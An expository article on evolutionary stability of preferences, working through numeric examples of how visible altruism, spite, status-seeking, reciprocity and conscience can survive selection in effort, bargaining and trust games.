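# Evolutionary stability of preferences and selection for non-selfish motives

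## How selection can act on motives instead of behaviour

The indirect evolutionary approach is a method in economics and evolutionary game theory for working out which preferences selection would leave in a population. It assumes that selection acts on preferences only indirectly. Preferences lead to actions, actions affect success, and success determines which preferences become common. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used the method to ask whether agents who care only about their own success must eventually displace all others, including altruists, spiteful agents, agents who repay good with good and harm with harm, and agents with moral scruples.

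Alger and Weibull (2018) surveyed the literature in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and concluded that selection favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that rare types almost never meet one another. Much of the theory concerns what happens when one of those conditions fails.

The same question has come up about AI agents. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that systems with wide discretion may outcompete morally constrained ones, because they can behave well when that is profitable while keeping their other profitable options. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, reply that this conclusion follows less directly once such systems deal with other parties, because a constraint also changes how those parties respond.

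### Why there are motives to select

Classic evolutionary game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in the early 1970s, gives each individual one built-in strategy. Strategies that produce more offspring spread, and individuals make no choices. In *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, the economist Ingela Alger (2022) points out that this is difficult to apply to people, because they face a great many kinds of interaction and selection would have had to supply a separate automatic response for each. The alternative is that people inherit preferences, understand the situation they are in, and choose based on those preferences.

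One reason to expect selection to produce animals that choose their own behaviour is that they can respond to conditions that change too quickly for selection to fix the best behaviour. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare selection to a firm's owner who sets incentives and leaves daily decisions to a manager who knows more about daily conditions. In their example, a foraging animal must divide its time among several foods and several places to look for each. If the odds of finding each food in each place stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix the best division of time directly. Usually the odds change too quickly, but how much each food contributes to survival and offspring stays constant. An inherited taste for a mixed diet can reflect those contributions, while the animal learns for itself where the food is.

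Robson and Robalino also ask why the inherited goal should be food or sex rather than offspring themselves. An individual has too few offspring to learn from. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual who tries each option once, commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B a third of the time. An individual born preferring A avoids this mistake and averages 5/3 offspring, compared with 4/3 for one who chooses B.

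An agent in these models has two payoff functions. The first is fitness, which many papers call material payoff and which determines whether a type spreads. We write w(x, y) for the fitness of someone who does x while the other party does y. The second is subjective utility, which the agent tries to maximize. When the two coincide, the agent has selfish preferences and is called *Homo oeconomicus*. In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt give the example of a person who could exploit a partner's trust but has a conscience that makes exploitation feel worse. The discomfort is part of subjective utility, not fitness. It can affect the person's fitness only by changing what the person does, so a conscience too weak to change the choice makes no difference to selection.

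Berninghaus and colleagues place the method between models in which rational actors choose everything, including their own dispositions, and models in which every element of behaviour evolves and nobody deliberates. They see no reason in principle to prefer any point on this range. They argue that the choice of model should depend on what actually produces the behaviour, even where different models make much the same predictions.

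Fitness need not be measured by number of children. Alger allows for cultural offspring, and some economic applications use a financial measure of success instead. A drawback of this flexibility is that economists generally do not model fitness at all, as Alger and Weibull note, and use the material payoffs of the game in its place.

### Where the idea came from

Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a party can gain an advantage by committing itself, and later results on visible motives support this. In 1976 Gary Becker suggested that the preferences economists took as given might largely result from selection for genetic fitness, a passage Collins quotes in *Becker on evolution and economics*. Becker had in mind self-interest, altruism towards kin and the desire for social distinction. His own model of altruism extended beyond kin, and Friedman, in *The Economics of Altruism*, reads it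 as an evolutionary explanation of why people also care about the welfare of non-relatives.

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) linked commitment to the origin of tastes. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but a reputation as a blusher can be very useful in transactions that require trust. The tastes that emerge in Frank's model are the ones that help people commit to actions they will later find unattractive.

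Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this idea into a formal method in 1992. They required preferences themselves to be evolutionarily stable, and showed that a disposition to reciprocate could meet this requirement in a small two-player game where the players knew each other's preferences. It is less clear who named the method the "indirect evolutionary approach". Alger and Weibull credit Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*. The other candidate is Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, which Ao and Wu cite alongside the 1992 paper as introducing the approach. The phrase seems to predate 1998, since *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* cites a 1995 working paper by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler with the phrase in its title.

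### A running example

A simple game from Alger's article is enough to show most of the mechanisms. Two individuals each choose an effort, x and y, of zero or more. The fitness of the one who chooses x is

w(x, y) = (m + ky)x − x²

The first term is the benefit of effort and the second is its cost. The positive number m is the return on a unit of effort when the other party makes no effort. Each unit of the other's effort changes that return by k, which lies between −1 and 1.

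When k is positive, the efforts are strategic complements, meaning that more effort by one party makes it worthwhile for the other to do more too. Teamwork is the usual example. When k is negative, they are strategic substitutes, as when two people fish the same lake and each one's catch leaves fewer fish for the other. (For a general game, the definition uses the cross-partial derivative ∂²w/∂x∂y, which here is just k.) In this particular game, k also determines whether the other's effort is welcome, because one more unit of y changes the first party's fitness by kx. In many public goods games, by contrast, another person's contribution helps everybody even though it reduces the benefit of making one's own.

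What will the two parties do? Economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions such that neither party would prefer to change its own, given what the other is doing. "Prefer" here refers to subjective utility, whatever that may be. For selfish agents it is fitness. An agent who expects y gains from extra effort until the marginal return, m + ky, equals the marginal cost, 2x, and so chooses x = (m + ky)/2. When both reason this way, they meet at

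x = m/(2 − k)

With m = 10 and k = 1/2, each chooses 6.67. The return per unit is then 13.33, which gives each a benefit of 88.89. Subtracting the cost of 44.44 leaves each with a fitness of 44.44.

Each would earn more, 50, if both chose 10. But selfish agents would not sustain this arrangement, since an agent who chooses 10 while the other stays at 6.67 earns only 33.33, and the other earns 55.56. In the substitutes version, with k = −1/2, selfish agents choose too much instead of too little. They choose 4 and earn 16 each, when they could have earned 16.67 each by choosing 3.33.

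### The invasion test

Whether an action can last in a population depends on the average fitness of those who take it compared with those who don't. Suppose that nearly everyone in a very large population, the residents, does x, while a small share ε of mutants does y. Partners meet at random, so everyone faces a resident with probability 1 − ε and a mutant with probability ε. A resident's average fitness is therefore (1 − ε)·w(x, x) + ε·w(x, y), and a mutant's is (1 − ε)·w(y, x) + ε·w(y, y). The action x is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative y, residents have the higher average fitness whenever mutants are rare enough.

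When ε is close to zero, both averages depend almost entirely on meetings with residents. Mutants therefore spread if they do better against residents than residents do against each other, and fail if they do worse. If the two types do equally well against residents, the outcome depends on how each does against mutants.

Suppose residents in the complements game choose 6.67, and one in a hundred individuals is a mutant who always chooses 8. A mutant earns 42.67 against a resident, while a resident earns 44.44 against another resident. When the rare meetings with mutants are included, residents average 44.49 and mutants 42.72, so the mutants die out. Mutants with any fixed effort other than 6.67 also die out, because against residents they earn 44.44 minus the square of the difference between their effort and 6.67.

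An evolutionarily stable action is always a Nash equilibrium action for agents who maximize fitness. Alger and Weibull observe that a population playing such an action behaves exactly like one made up of selfish individuals who choose freely. If selection worked on actions alone, one could treat everybody as if they were selfish, at least in large populations with random meetings.

When a mutation changes what someone wants, the residents share one utility function and the mutants have another. The test is still a comparison of average fitness, but calculating fitness first requires working out what people with these utility functions will do when they meet. Güth and Peleg describe the analysis as two steps. They first solve the game for given preferences, using subjective utility, and then put the resulting actions into the fitness function to see which type has higher fitness. A preference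 is evolutionarily stable if its holders have higher fitness than any rare mutant type.

### Two time scales

The two steps correspond to processes that run at different speeds. People can change what they do in an afternoon, while the mix of preferences in a population changes only as its members are replaced or adopt one another's ways. Sandholm (1998), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, modelled both processes running at once. He assumed that learning is so much faster than selection that behaviour reaches equilibrium immediately after every small shift in preferences. Possajennikov (2004), in *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games*, also separated the two processes. Agents in his model learn strategies according to their preferences, while fitness changes the distribution of those preferences.

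In Sandholm's model everyone chooses between two actions, A and B, and a person's payoff from an action is its fitness plus a private bias for or against it. Selection acts only on the fitness part. When A yields the higher fitness, people with a strong enough bias towards A choose it and do better than the rest, so their biases become more common. In a contest such as Hawk–Dove, where an action yields less fitness the more people use it, the extra A-players lead some nearly indifferent people to switch to B, and aggregate behaviour adjusts smoothly. In a coordination game the nearly indifferent people move to A as well, which makes A still more attractive. Sandholm proves that a gradual drift in preferences can then eliminate a stable equilibrium, so that a sizeable part of the population switches actions instantly on an evolutionary timescale.

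The assumption that people reach equilibrium is strong, and Alger and Weibull state it in a weaker form. They claim only that if a population happens to be in equilibrium, mutants should not be able to invade it there, not that populations always play equilibria.

Coordination games cause a further difficulty because the same preferences can lead to more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag earn R each, where R is greater than 1. A hunter who goes for a hare always earns 1, and one who goes for the stag alone earns nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium and so is both hunting hare, so the preferences of two selfish hunters do not determine whether they each earn R or 1. Alger and Weibull therefore call preferences stable only if residents do strictly better than mutants in every equilibrium. Their condition for instability is much easier to meet,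 since it requires only one kind of mutant that does better in one equilibrium whenever it is rare enough. Some preferences are therefore neither stable nor unstable, and showing that selfishness is "not stable" is a weaker result than showing that it is unstable.

Researchers still use this set-up. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) applies it to agents who learn from mistaken models of the world, and keeps the assumption about relative speeds. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) models how regard for others evolves in two-person games with two strategies and perfect information.

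### When nobody's payoff depends on anyone else

Setting k to zero in the running example removes the interaction. Fitness becomes 10x − x², which depends only on an individual's own effort x, and the best choice is 5, for a fitness of 25. Suppose a mutant enjoys effort for its own sake, so that its subjective utility is its fitness plus 2x. It maximises this utility by choosing 6, which gives it a fitness of 24. The enjoyment does not help the mutant's type spread, and selfish residents keep the mutant out.

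More generally, in decision problems, where each person's fitness depends only on that person's own action, Alger and Weibull find that selfish preferences are stable against every type that behaves differently, and that every such type is unstable. The result is limited to types that behave differently because selection cannot remove a motive that never affects behaviour. An altruist in this situation, who values the other's fitness but cannot affect it, also chooses 5 and earns 25.

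The result also assumes that people perceive their situation correctly. If everyone took the return on effort to be 8 when it was really 10, a selfish agent would choose 4 and earn 24, while the agent with the extra taste for effort would choose 5 and earn the full 25, because that taste would offset the misperception. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that non-selfish preferences may be stable when people misperceive their situation, but they set those cases aside as a separate literature.

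With accurate perception, then, non-selfish motives that affect behaviour cannot benefit an agent in isolation, so any advantage must come from interaction. In the running example, with k back at 1/2, suppose an agent's preferences lead it to choose 7 instead of 6.67. If its partner stays at 6.67, the agent loses 0.11. But each additional unit of effort from the partner now raises the agent's payoff by 3.5, so the partner would have to raise its effort by only a little over 0.03 to make up the loss. A mutant with unusual preferences can therefore gain if those preferences change what its partner does, which depends first on whether the partner can see them.

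## How visible altruism or spite changes what others do

Suppose that partners know each other's motives before they choose their efforts. Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, worked out which motives selection would favour in that case, using the fitness function of the running example. Agents in their model differ only in the weight they give to a partner's fitness. An agent with altruism weight α who expects its partner to choose y picks the effort x that maximizes

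w(x, y) + α·w(y, x)

A selfish agent has α = 0, and an agent with α = 1 cares about its partner's fitness as much as its own. An agent with a negative α is spiteful and will give up some of its own fitness to reduce its partner's.

Bester and Güth ruled out spite by considering only weights from 0 to 1 on the other player's payoff. They found that altruism is stable when efforts are strategic complements and selfishness is stable when they are substitutes. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bolle (2000) pointed out that the result for substitutes came from leaving out negative weights. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters.

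### From motives to efforts

One more unit of effort changes an agent's own fitness by m + ky − 2x and its partner's by ky. The agent keeps adding effort until its own gain plus α times its partner's gain comes to zero. If the partner has weight β and reasons in the same way, the two conditions are

m + ky − 2x + αky = 0

m + kx − 2y + βkx = 0

Solving each condition for the agent's own effort gives

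x = m/2 + (1 + α)(k/2)y

y = m/2 + (1 + β)(k/2)x

Each of these is a reaction line, which gives one party's best effort for every effort the other might make. The altruism weight affects only the slope of the line, so a motive in this game is a matter of how strongly an agent responds to its partner. The two lines cross at

x = m[2 + (1 + α)k] / [4 − (1 + α)(1 + β)k²]

and the formula for y is the same with α and β exchanged. Both weights appear in both formulas, so a change in one agent's motive also changes what its partner does.

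In the complements game with m = 10 and k = 1/2, an altruist with weight 1/3 has the reaction line x = 5 + y/3, and a selfish partner has y = 5 + x/4. The lines cross where the altruist chooses 7.27 and the selfish agent chooses 6.82, whereas two selfish agents would each choose 6.67. The selfish agent works harder with an altruist purely out of self-interest, because the altruist's extra effort raises the return on the selfish agent's own effort.

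This may seem to require a lot of insight into other people's minds. But Alger points out that the same pair of equations appears in biological models of negotiation, where each individual inherits a rule for responding to what its partner did in the previous round. If the altruist and the selfish agent both start at 5 and follow their reaction lines, they move to 6.67 and 6.25, then to 7.08 and 6.67, then to 7.22 and 6.77, and so on towards the same equilibrium. Neither has to know why the other responds as it does. (In the biological models the fixed part of the rule, here 5, can evolve as well as the slope.)

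### Why a little altruism can pay

The altruist in this example earns 44.63, slightly more than the 44.44 that a selfish agent earns when paired with another selfish agent. The gain is the difference between two effects.

The altruist exerts 0.61 more effort than a selfish agent would. If its partner's effort had stayed at 6.67, this would have lowered the altruist's payoff by 0.37. But the partner adds 0.15 units of effort, each worth kx, or about 3.64, to the altruist. This raises the altruist's payoff by 0.55, for a net gain of 0.18.

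Halving the altruist's weight to 1/6 cuts its extra effort by about half, to 0.30, and the fitness it gains from its partner's response also falls by about half, to 0.26. Its direct loss of fitness falls by about three quarters, to 0.09, because the loss depends on the square of the extra effort. A selfish agent already chooses the effort that maximizes its own fitness given what its partner does, so a small departure from that effort reduces its fitness very little. The gain from the partner's response shrinks only roughly in proportion to the extra effort. If the altruism is weak enough, the gain must therefore exceed the direct loss, provided that the partner responds in a way that helps the altruist.

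Too much altruism still leaves an agent worse off than selfish agents. In this game, a lone altruist among selfish agents earns more than they do for any weight up to about 0.52, and earns the most at about 0.26. A perfect altruist, with a weight of 1, would choose 8.57 and earn only 42.86.

The mechanism also depends on the partner taking the altruist's motive into account. If a selfish partner ignored it and always chose 6.67, the altruist with weight 1/3 would earn 44.14, less than the residents earn.

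### The stable weight

Once altruists have taken over, the next mutant faces a different calculation. In a population where everyone has weight α, agents already exert more effort than is best for their own fitness, so a further unit has a direct cost even when it is small. The first-order condition gives the size of this cost. Rearranged, it reads

m + ky − 2x = −αky

The left-hand side is the effect of one more unit of effort on the agent's own fitness, so the direct cost is αky. Against this, a resident partner moves along its own reaction line and adds (1 + α)k/2 units for each extra unit from the mutant. Each of those is worth kx. A mutant that barely differs from the residents chooses almost the same effort as they do, so x and y are equal and the terms kx and ky cancel. Cost and benefit balance when

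α = (1 + α)k/2

which gives the stable weight

α* = k/(2 − k)

The stable altruism weight equals the slope of the residents' reaction line. When residents in the complements game have a weight of 0.1, their reaction line has a slope of 0.275, and a slightly more altruistic mutant gains more from the residents' response than it loses through its extra altruism. When they have a weight of 0.6, the slope is only 0.4, and a slightly less altruistic mutant does better. Selection therefore pushes the weight towards 1/3 from both sides.

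This balance concerns small changes, but in the running example the stable population also resists large ones. A mutant that chooses effort x against residents whose weight is 1/3 earns 46.88 minus 5/6 of the square of x − 7.5, whatever its motive. It can match the residents only by also choosing 7.5. (Mutants that do so and then treat each other better are a different threat, and the comparison of altruism weights doesn't cover them.)

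Bester and Güth expressed their answer differently, using two weights that add up to one. As 鵜野 (Uno) explains in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese review of their article, the stable weight on one's own fitness is (2 − k)/2, which leaves k/2 for the partner. Dividing the partner's weight by one's own gives k/(2 − k). Alger and Weibull's survey gives k/2 as the altruism weight itself, but that value doesn't satisfy the condition for stability.

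As k rises towards 1, α* approaches 1, so agents whose efforts strongly reinforce each other end up giving a partner almost as much weight as themselves. But α* falls only to −1/3 as k falls towards −1.

### When altruism takes over

With k = 1/2 and everyone at the stable weight of 1/3, effort is 7.5 and fitness is 46.88, compared with 6.67 and 44.44 in a selfish population. Fitness would be 50 if both agents chose an effort of 10, but only perfect altruists would do that. Selection stops at 1/3 because beyond that weight, an agent loses more fitness from its extra effort than it gains from its partner's response.

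The table below gives the fitness of selfish agents and of agents with the stable weight in each pairing, for both versions of the game.

| Agent | Partner | Complements (k = 1/2, α = 1/3) | Substitutes (k = −1/2, α = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 44.44 | 16.00 |
| Selfish | Not selfish | 46.49 | 15.58 |
| Not selfish | Selfish | 44.63 | 16.07 |
| Not selfish | Not selfish | 46.88 | 15.63 |

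In the complements game, the selfish partner of an altruist earns 46.49, while the altruist earns 44.63. Uno lists as a general result of the model that the more altruistic agent in any pair earns less than the other. This disadvantage is a common reason for thinking that altruism must die out.

Types compete on average fitness, and a selfish agent benefits from an altruist only when they meet. When altruists are rare, selfish agents nearly always meet each other and earn 44.44. If one individual in a hundred is an altruist, selfish agents average 44.46, because only one in a hundred of their meetings brings the higher payoff from meeting an altruist, while altruists average 44.65. Altruists don't need to find each other to gain this advantage, since 99 in a hundred of their meetings are with selfish agents.

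Whether a single altruist earns more than the average of the others depends on the size of the population. In a population of twelve, it would earn very slightly less than the average of the other eleven, because the individual it meets raises that average by almost 0.19. It would earn more than the others' average in a population of fourteen.

When altruists are common, a selfish mutant earns more than each altruist it meets. But its partner sees that it is selfish and puts in less effort, so the mutant earns 46.49, while altruists paired with each other earn 46.88. Altruists also have the higher average payoff at every intermediate mix of the two types, so in a large population they spread until no selfish agents are left.

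However, a rare altruist earns only about 0.4 per cent more than the residents, and it would lose this advantage if making its motive visible reduced its payoff by more than 0.18.

### When spite takes over

In the fishing game, with k = −1/2, the stable weight is −0.2. A spiteful agent with this weight who meets a selfish one chooses an effort of 4.21 instead of 4. Its partner finds fewer fish and cuts back to 3.95. The spiteful agent's extra effort lowers its own payoff by 0.04, but the partner's cutback raises it by 0.11, so it earns 16.07 in a population where selfish agents earn 16.

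Stronger spite works too. In Alger's example, a mutant with a weight of −1/2 chooses 4.52, its selfish partner chooses 3.87, and the mutant earns 16.02. Two such mutants would each choose 4.44 and earn 14.81, but this hardly matters while mutants are rare.

As spite spreads, spiteful agents meet fewer selfish partners who reduce their effort in response. When everyone has reached the stable weight of −0.2, effort is 4.17 instead of 4 and fitness is 15.63 instead of 16, so everyone is worse off than in the selfish population, which was already overfishing. Selfishness cannot return, because a lone selfish agent among spiteful ones earns only 15.58. The choice between the two motives has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, because spite does better against either type of partner, yet two spiteful agents do worse than two selfish ones.

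Spite is easier to establish in a small population because the spiteful mutant's partner earns less than other residents, which lowers the average payoff the mutant has to beat.

"Better off" and "worse off" here refer only to the two players. Uno offers an interpretation in which the players are firms with no production costs and fitness is profit. With positive k, each firm sets a price, and altruism towards the rival raises both prices from 6.67 to 7.5, so the firms earn more at their customers' expense. With negative k, each firm chooses how much to produce. Spite increases output and lowers the price from 4 to 3.75, so customers benefit and the firms earn less.

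### Why complements favour altruism

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes altruism as stable where actions benefit the other party and spite as stable where they harm it. This is accurate for the running example, where the sign of k determines both whether actions help or harm and the direction of the partner's response. In games where one does not predict the other, the direction of the response determines which preference is stable.

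An altruist does more of what helps its partner and less of what harms it. If their actions are complements, the partner does the same in return, which benefits the altruist. For example, the partner contributes more to a joint project when the altruist does, and holds back from something harmful when the altruist holds back.

If actions are substitutes, the partner moves in the opposite direction. When an altruist puts more into a shared project, its partner puts in less, and when it leaves more fish in the lake, its partner catches them. Spite now has the advantage, because a spiteful agent that contributes less to the project leads its partner to make up part of the difference, and one that fishes more leads its partner to fish less. A spiteful population therefore contributes less and fishes more than a selfish one, and both changes take it further from what would be best for everyone.

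If the partner doesn't respond, altruism only lowers the altruist's own fitness. Suppose that each unit of a partner's effort adds 2 to an agent's fitness whatever the agent does, so that w(x, y) = 10x − x² + 2y. Two selfish agents each choose an effort of 5 and have a fitness of 35. An altruist that puts a weight of 1/3 on its partner's fitness chooses 5.33. This adds 0.67 to the partner's fitness, but the partner has no reason to change its own effort, even though the altruism is as visible as before. The altruist ends up with a fitness of 34.89 and loses out to the selfish residents.

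Alger and Weibull extended the rule beyond this family of games in a 2012 paper. Under their general condition, a stable altruism weight must equal the change in the partner's action divided by the change in the agent's own action when the agent's motive shifts slightly. In the running example, this ratio is the slope of the residents' reaction line. The ratio, and therefore the stable weight, is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero when neither party's action affects the other's incentives.

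The result assumes that the population is very large, meetings are random, the fitness function is smooth, and a partner's action always affects one's fitness. It also assumes that every pair of weights between −1 and 1 leads to exactly one equilibrium, and it compares only agents who differ in that weight. Even then, it gives only a necessary condition on the sign of a stable weight and doesn't guarantee that a stable weight exists.

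Alger and Weibull suggest that how our ancestors got their food may have affected how altruistic they became. Hunting big game usually takes teamwork, so each hunter's effort makes the others' more productive, while people who gather scarce food compete for it. The theory would then allow more altruism among the hunters. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require separating the effect of food production from the effects of other differences between the groups, including how closely related their members were.

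### Almost every smooth game

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, applied the argument about small steps to any bias that can vary smoothly in strength, not just altruism or spite. In their model, an agent maximizes its fitness plus a second term, called a disposition, which might be concern for the other party, overconfidence or a desire for status. A single number gives the disposition's strength and direction, and at zero the agent is selfish.

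A weak disposition directly lowers an agent's fitness by a negligible amount, for the reason already given, but its effect on the opponent is generally not negligible. If a slight bias in one direction provokes a harmful response, one in the opposite direction provokes a helpful response. Heifetz and colleagues prove that for almost every combination of game and disposition, some non-zero strength of the disposition gives an agent higher fitness than selfishness does against a selfish opponent. Selection therefore will not produce a population made up entirely of selfish agents. There are exceptions, such as k = 0, where the opponent doesn't respond, but a slight change in the payoffs would remove them.

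The theorem covers a wide range of selection processes. It requires only that types with higher average fitness grow faster than types with lower fitness, and that every strength of the disposition is present at the start. Types can grow by having more children, being imitated more often or taking part in a larger share of interactions. The same reasoning applies when a person hires someone with different preferences to act for them, so it also bears on managers' incentive contracts.

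Heifetz and colleagues conclude that the population does not converge to pure selfishness, but they do not show that selfish agents disappear or that any particular bias prevails. Their result also requires continuous actions and smooth payoffs. In a game with only two actions, a slight bias will usually leave an agent's choice unchanged, so the opponent has nothing to respond to.

Their main theorem, like the other results above, assumes that people can see each other's motives perfectly. Uno recounts that Bester and Güth defended this assumption by citing Frank's work on emotion, which claims that breathing, tone of voice and tension in the face allow people to predict a stranger's behaviour even after a brief encounter. Possajennikov finds that only selfish preferences are stable when motives are completely hidden.

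Even with visible motives, the outcome depends on which motives vary in the population. Suppose that agents in the running example vary in their desire for status instead of in altruism. As in an example from Heifetz and colleagues, let subjective utility be fitness plus s times the difference between an agent's effort and the average effort in the population. With s = 1, an agent who meets a selfish partner chooses 7.2 in the complements game and earns 44.64, compared with 44.44 for the selfish residents. In the substitutes game it chooses 4.53 and earns 16.02, compared with 16. In both games an agent gains by being visibly committed to more effort than a selfish agent would choose. The desire for status provides this commitment in both games, so it can invade both populations. Altruism provides it only in the complements game, where k is positive, and spite only in the substitutes game,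 where k is negative, so each can invade only one population.

The stable level of effort also depends on which preference varies. In the complements game, effort settles at 7.27 with a fitness of 46.28 if only the desire for status varies, compared with 7.5 and 46.88 if only altruism does. Alger considers it an open question how far results for one class of preferences carry over to another, since theory alone doesn't determine which classes to consider. In biology, Erol Akçay and colleagues multiplied an agent's fitness by a power of its partner's instead of adding the two, and still found that complements raise effort above the selfish level.

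## Reciprocity and trustworthiness

An altruist with a weight of 1/3 puts that weight on every partner's payoff, even if the partner takes advantage of it. Many people are more selective, and will give something up to help a person who has been kind to them or to hurt a person who has not. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls this intrinsic reciprocity. A reciprocal agent still maximizes its own payoff plus a weight times its partner's, but in some models the weight depends on how the agent expects its partner to behave, and in others on what the partner is like.

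Sobel illustrates the difference with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the proposer offers 20 out of 100. A responder who puts a fixed weight α on the proposer's payoff accepts if 20 + 80α is positive, that is, if α is above −1/4, regardless of what else the proposer could have offered. A reciprocating responder, however, might accept if the proposer's only alternative was to keep 20 and offer 80, but refuse if the proposer could have offered an even split. Experiments have confirmed this pattern.

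A weight that depends on expectations can also make hostility self-fulfilling. In another of Sobel's examples, a man wants to see a fight and a woman wants to go to the opera, but both would rather go together than alone. Each puts a weight of 0.8 on the other's payoff when expecting to end up together, and −0.8 when expecting to end up apart. Suppose that going together is worth 2 to the one who preferred that event and 1 to the other, and that going alone is worth 0. For someone who expects to end up apart, joining the other is worth 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, which is less than the 0 from going alone. Both therefore stay apart, although they would want to go together if they expected to.

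### Reciprocity as a motive and as a policy

Selfish agents also return favours if they expect to meet again. Harris (2018), in *Preferences and Cooperation*, uses a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by b. With b = 3, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn nothing, and an agent who defects on a cooperator earns 3. Suppose that two selfish agents play this game repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. Defecting brings 3 once and nothing afterwards. Continuing to cooperate brings an expected total of 2/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 if δ is at least 1/3.

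Sobel calls this instrumental reciprocity. Noeske (2011) explains in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs* that other authors call it weak reciprocity and call the intrinsic kind strong reciprocity. The agents in the repeated game have selfish preferences throughout, and the theory of repeated games is enough to explain why they cooperate. They would defect in a round they knew to be the last. An agent with intrinsic reciprocity might still repay kindness or punish unkindness in that round, even if doing so reduced its own fitness. Selection might be expected to remove this willingness to give up fitness for no later gain, so only intrinsic reciprocity needs a theory of how preferences survive.

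Instrumental and intrinsic reciprocity can be hard to tell apart in practice. Sobel imagines an executive who loses his job and sabotages his old company. If he does it to influence how people treat him in future, he should be less inclined to do it near retirement, and he may need others to know he did it. If he does it out of resentment, his age shouldn't matter, but it should matter whether his boss had any choice and how she treated him before. Sobel concedes that almost every exchange outside a laboratory is part of some longer relationship, so a determined theorist could explain nearly everything as instrumental. He favors intrinsic reciprocity because it often gives a clearer and more intuitive explanation. Harris mentions that the two may be historically linked, since early societies may have learned to cooperate and punish through repeated dealings, and people may then have internalized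 these norms as preferences.

### Why visible resentment pays

According to Noeske, the people in Güth and Yaari's 1992 model tend to reject unfair offers in ultimatum bargaining but get no satisfaction from making fair ones. Their reciprocity therefore consists entirely of punishment. In *On the Evolution of Preferences*, Gamba (2011) attributes the success of this reciprocity to commitment, which works only because other people can see the preference.

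Suppose a proposer can split 10 evenly or keep 8 and offer 2. A selfish responder accepts the 2. A resentful responder refuses it, because accepting an unfair offer feels like a loss of 3, which outweighs the 2. Once the offer is made, refusing only lowers the responder's fitness from 2 to 0. But a proposer who can see the resentment offers 5, knowing that an offer of 2 would be refused and leave the proposer with nothing. The resentful responder therefore gets 5, while a selfish one gets 2.

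If everyone is equally likely to be proposer or responder, a resentful mutant among selfish residents averages 6.5, while the residents average 5. Both types offer 5 to the resentful and 2 to the selfish, so they do equally well as proposers, but the resentful earn 3 more as responders. The resentful type therefore averages 1.5 more than the selfish type however common it is, and it takes over.

Resentful responders lose nothing here because proposers avoid provoking them, whereas an altruist in the complements game gives up some payoff through extra effort in every interaction. The population's average payoff stays at 5, since resentment changes only how people divide the 10. If proposers couldn't see who was resentful, they would offer 2 to everyone while resentful responders were rare, and those responders would lose 2 every time they refused. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler found, however,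 that the preference can survive unseen in a small population. In his 1995 article, Güth extended the argument to people who retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage.

A willingness to reward, by contrast, is costly whenever the promise works, because the agent then has to deliver the reward. Sobel describes a model by Florian Herold in which a leader can give a follower a costly gift, and the follower can then reward the leader, punish the leader or do nothing. Rewarding and punishing are both costly for the follower. People interact in small groups that re-form each generation, and they know the mix of preferences in their group but not their own partner's preferences.

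When all followers are selfish, leaders give nothing. A follower who would reward a gift never has to, and loses nothing by having this preference. Some groups will by chance contain enough rewarders to make giving worthwhile, and everyone in those groups does better than people elsewhere, so the preference can spread. A rare punisher is at a disadvantage because it keeps lowering its own payoff to punish leaders who give nothing, and Herold finds that a population of selfish followers can keep punishers from spreading. A population of only punishers is also stable. Its leaders give, so the punishers seldom have to act, and groups with enough selfish followers to make leaders stop giving do worse than the rest.

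### A visible conscience

Güth and Kliemt applied the indirect approach to trust in 1998. Alger and Weibull summarize the result as showing that trustworthiness may be evolutionarily stable if others can observe it. A simple game illustrates the idea. A truster decides whether to trust a trustee. Without trust, each earns 1. If the truster trusts and the trustee rewards the trust, each earns 2. If the trustee exploits it, the trustee earns 3 and the truster earns nothing.

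A selfish trustee exploits trust because it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 2. A trustee with a conscience suffers a subjective cost from exploiting, and rewards trust if this cost is greater than 1. When everyone can see who has a conscience, trusters trust only those who do. As trustees, people with a conscience therefore earn 2 and selfish people earn 1. As trusters, the two types do equally well, since both can see whom to trust. A conscience therefore gives its holder an average advantage of 0.5 across the two roles, whether it is rare or common. Unlike resentment in the bargaining game, it also raises the population's average fitness, from 1 to 2.

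A fixed altruism weight, α, can also make people trustworthy, but anyone altruistic enough to be trustworthy will also trust people who are certain to exploit them. For an altruistic trustee, rewarding trust is worth 2 + 2α and exploiting it is worth 3, so the trustee rewards trust if α is greater than 1/2. For an altruistic truster who meets a known exploiter, trusting is worth 3α and not trusting is worth 1 + α, so the truster also trusts if α is greater than 1/2. The table gives average fitness over the two roles when motives are visible.

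| Agent | With a selfish partner | With a partner who has a conscience | With an altruist (α above 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conscience | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Altruist | 1 | 2 | 2 |

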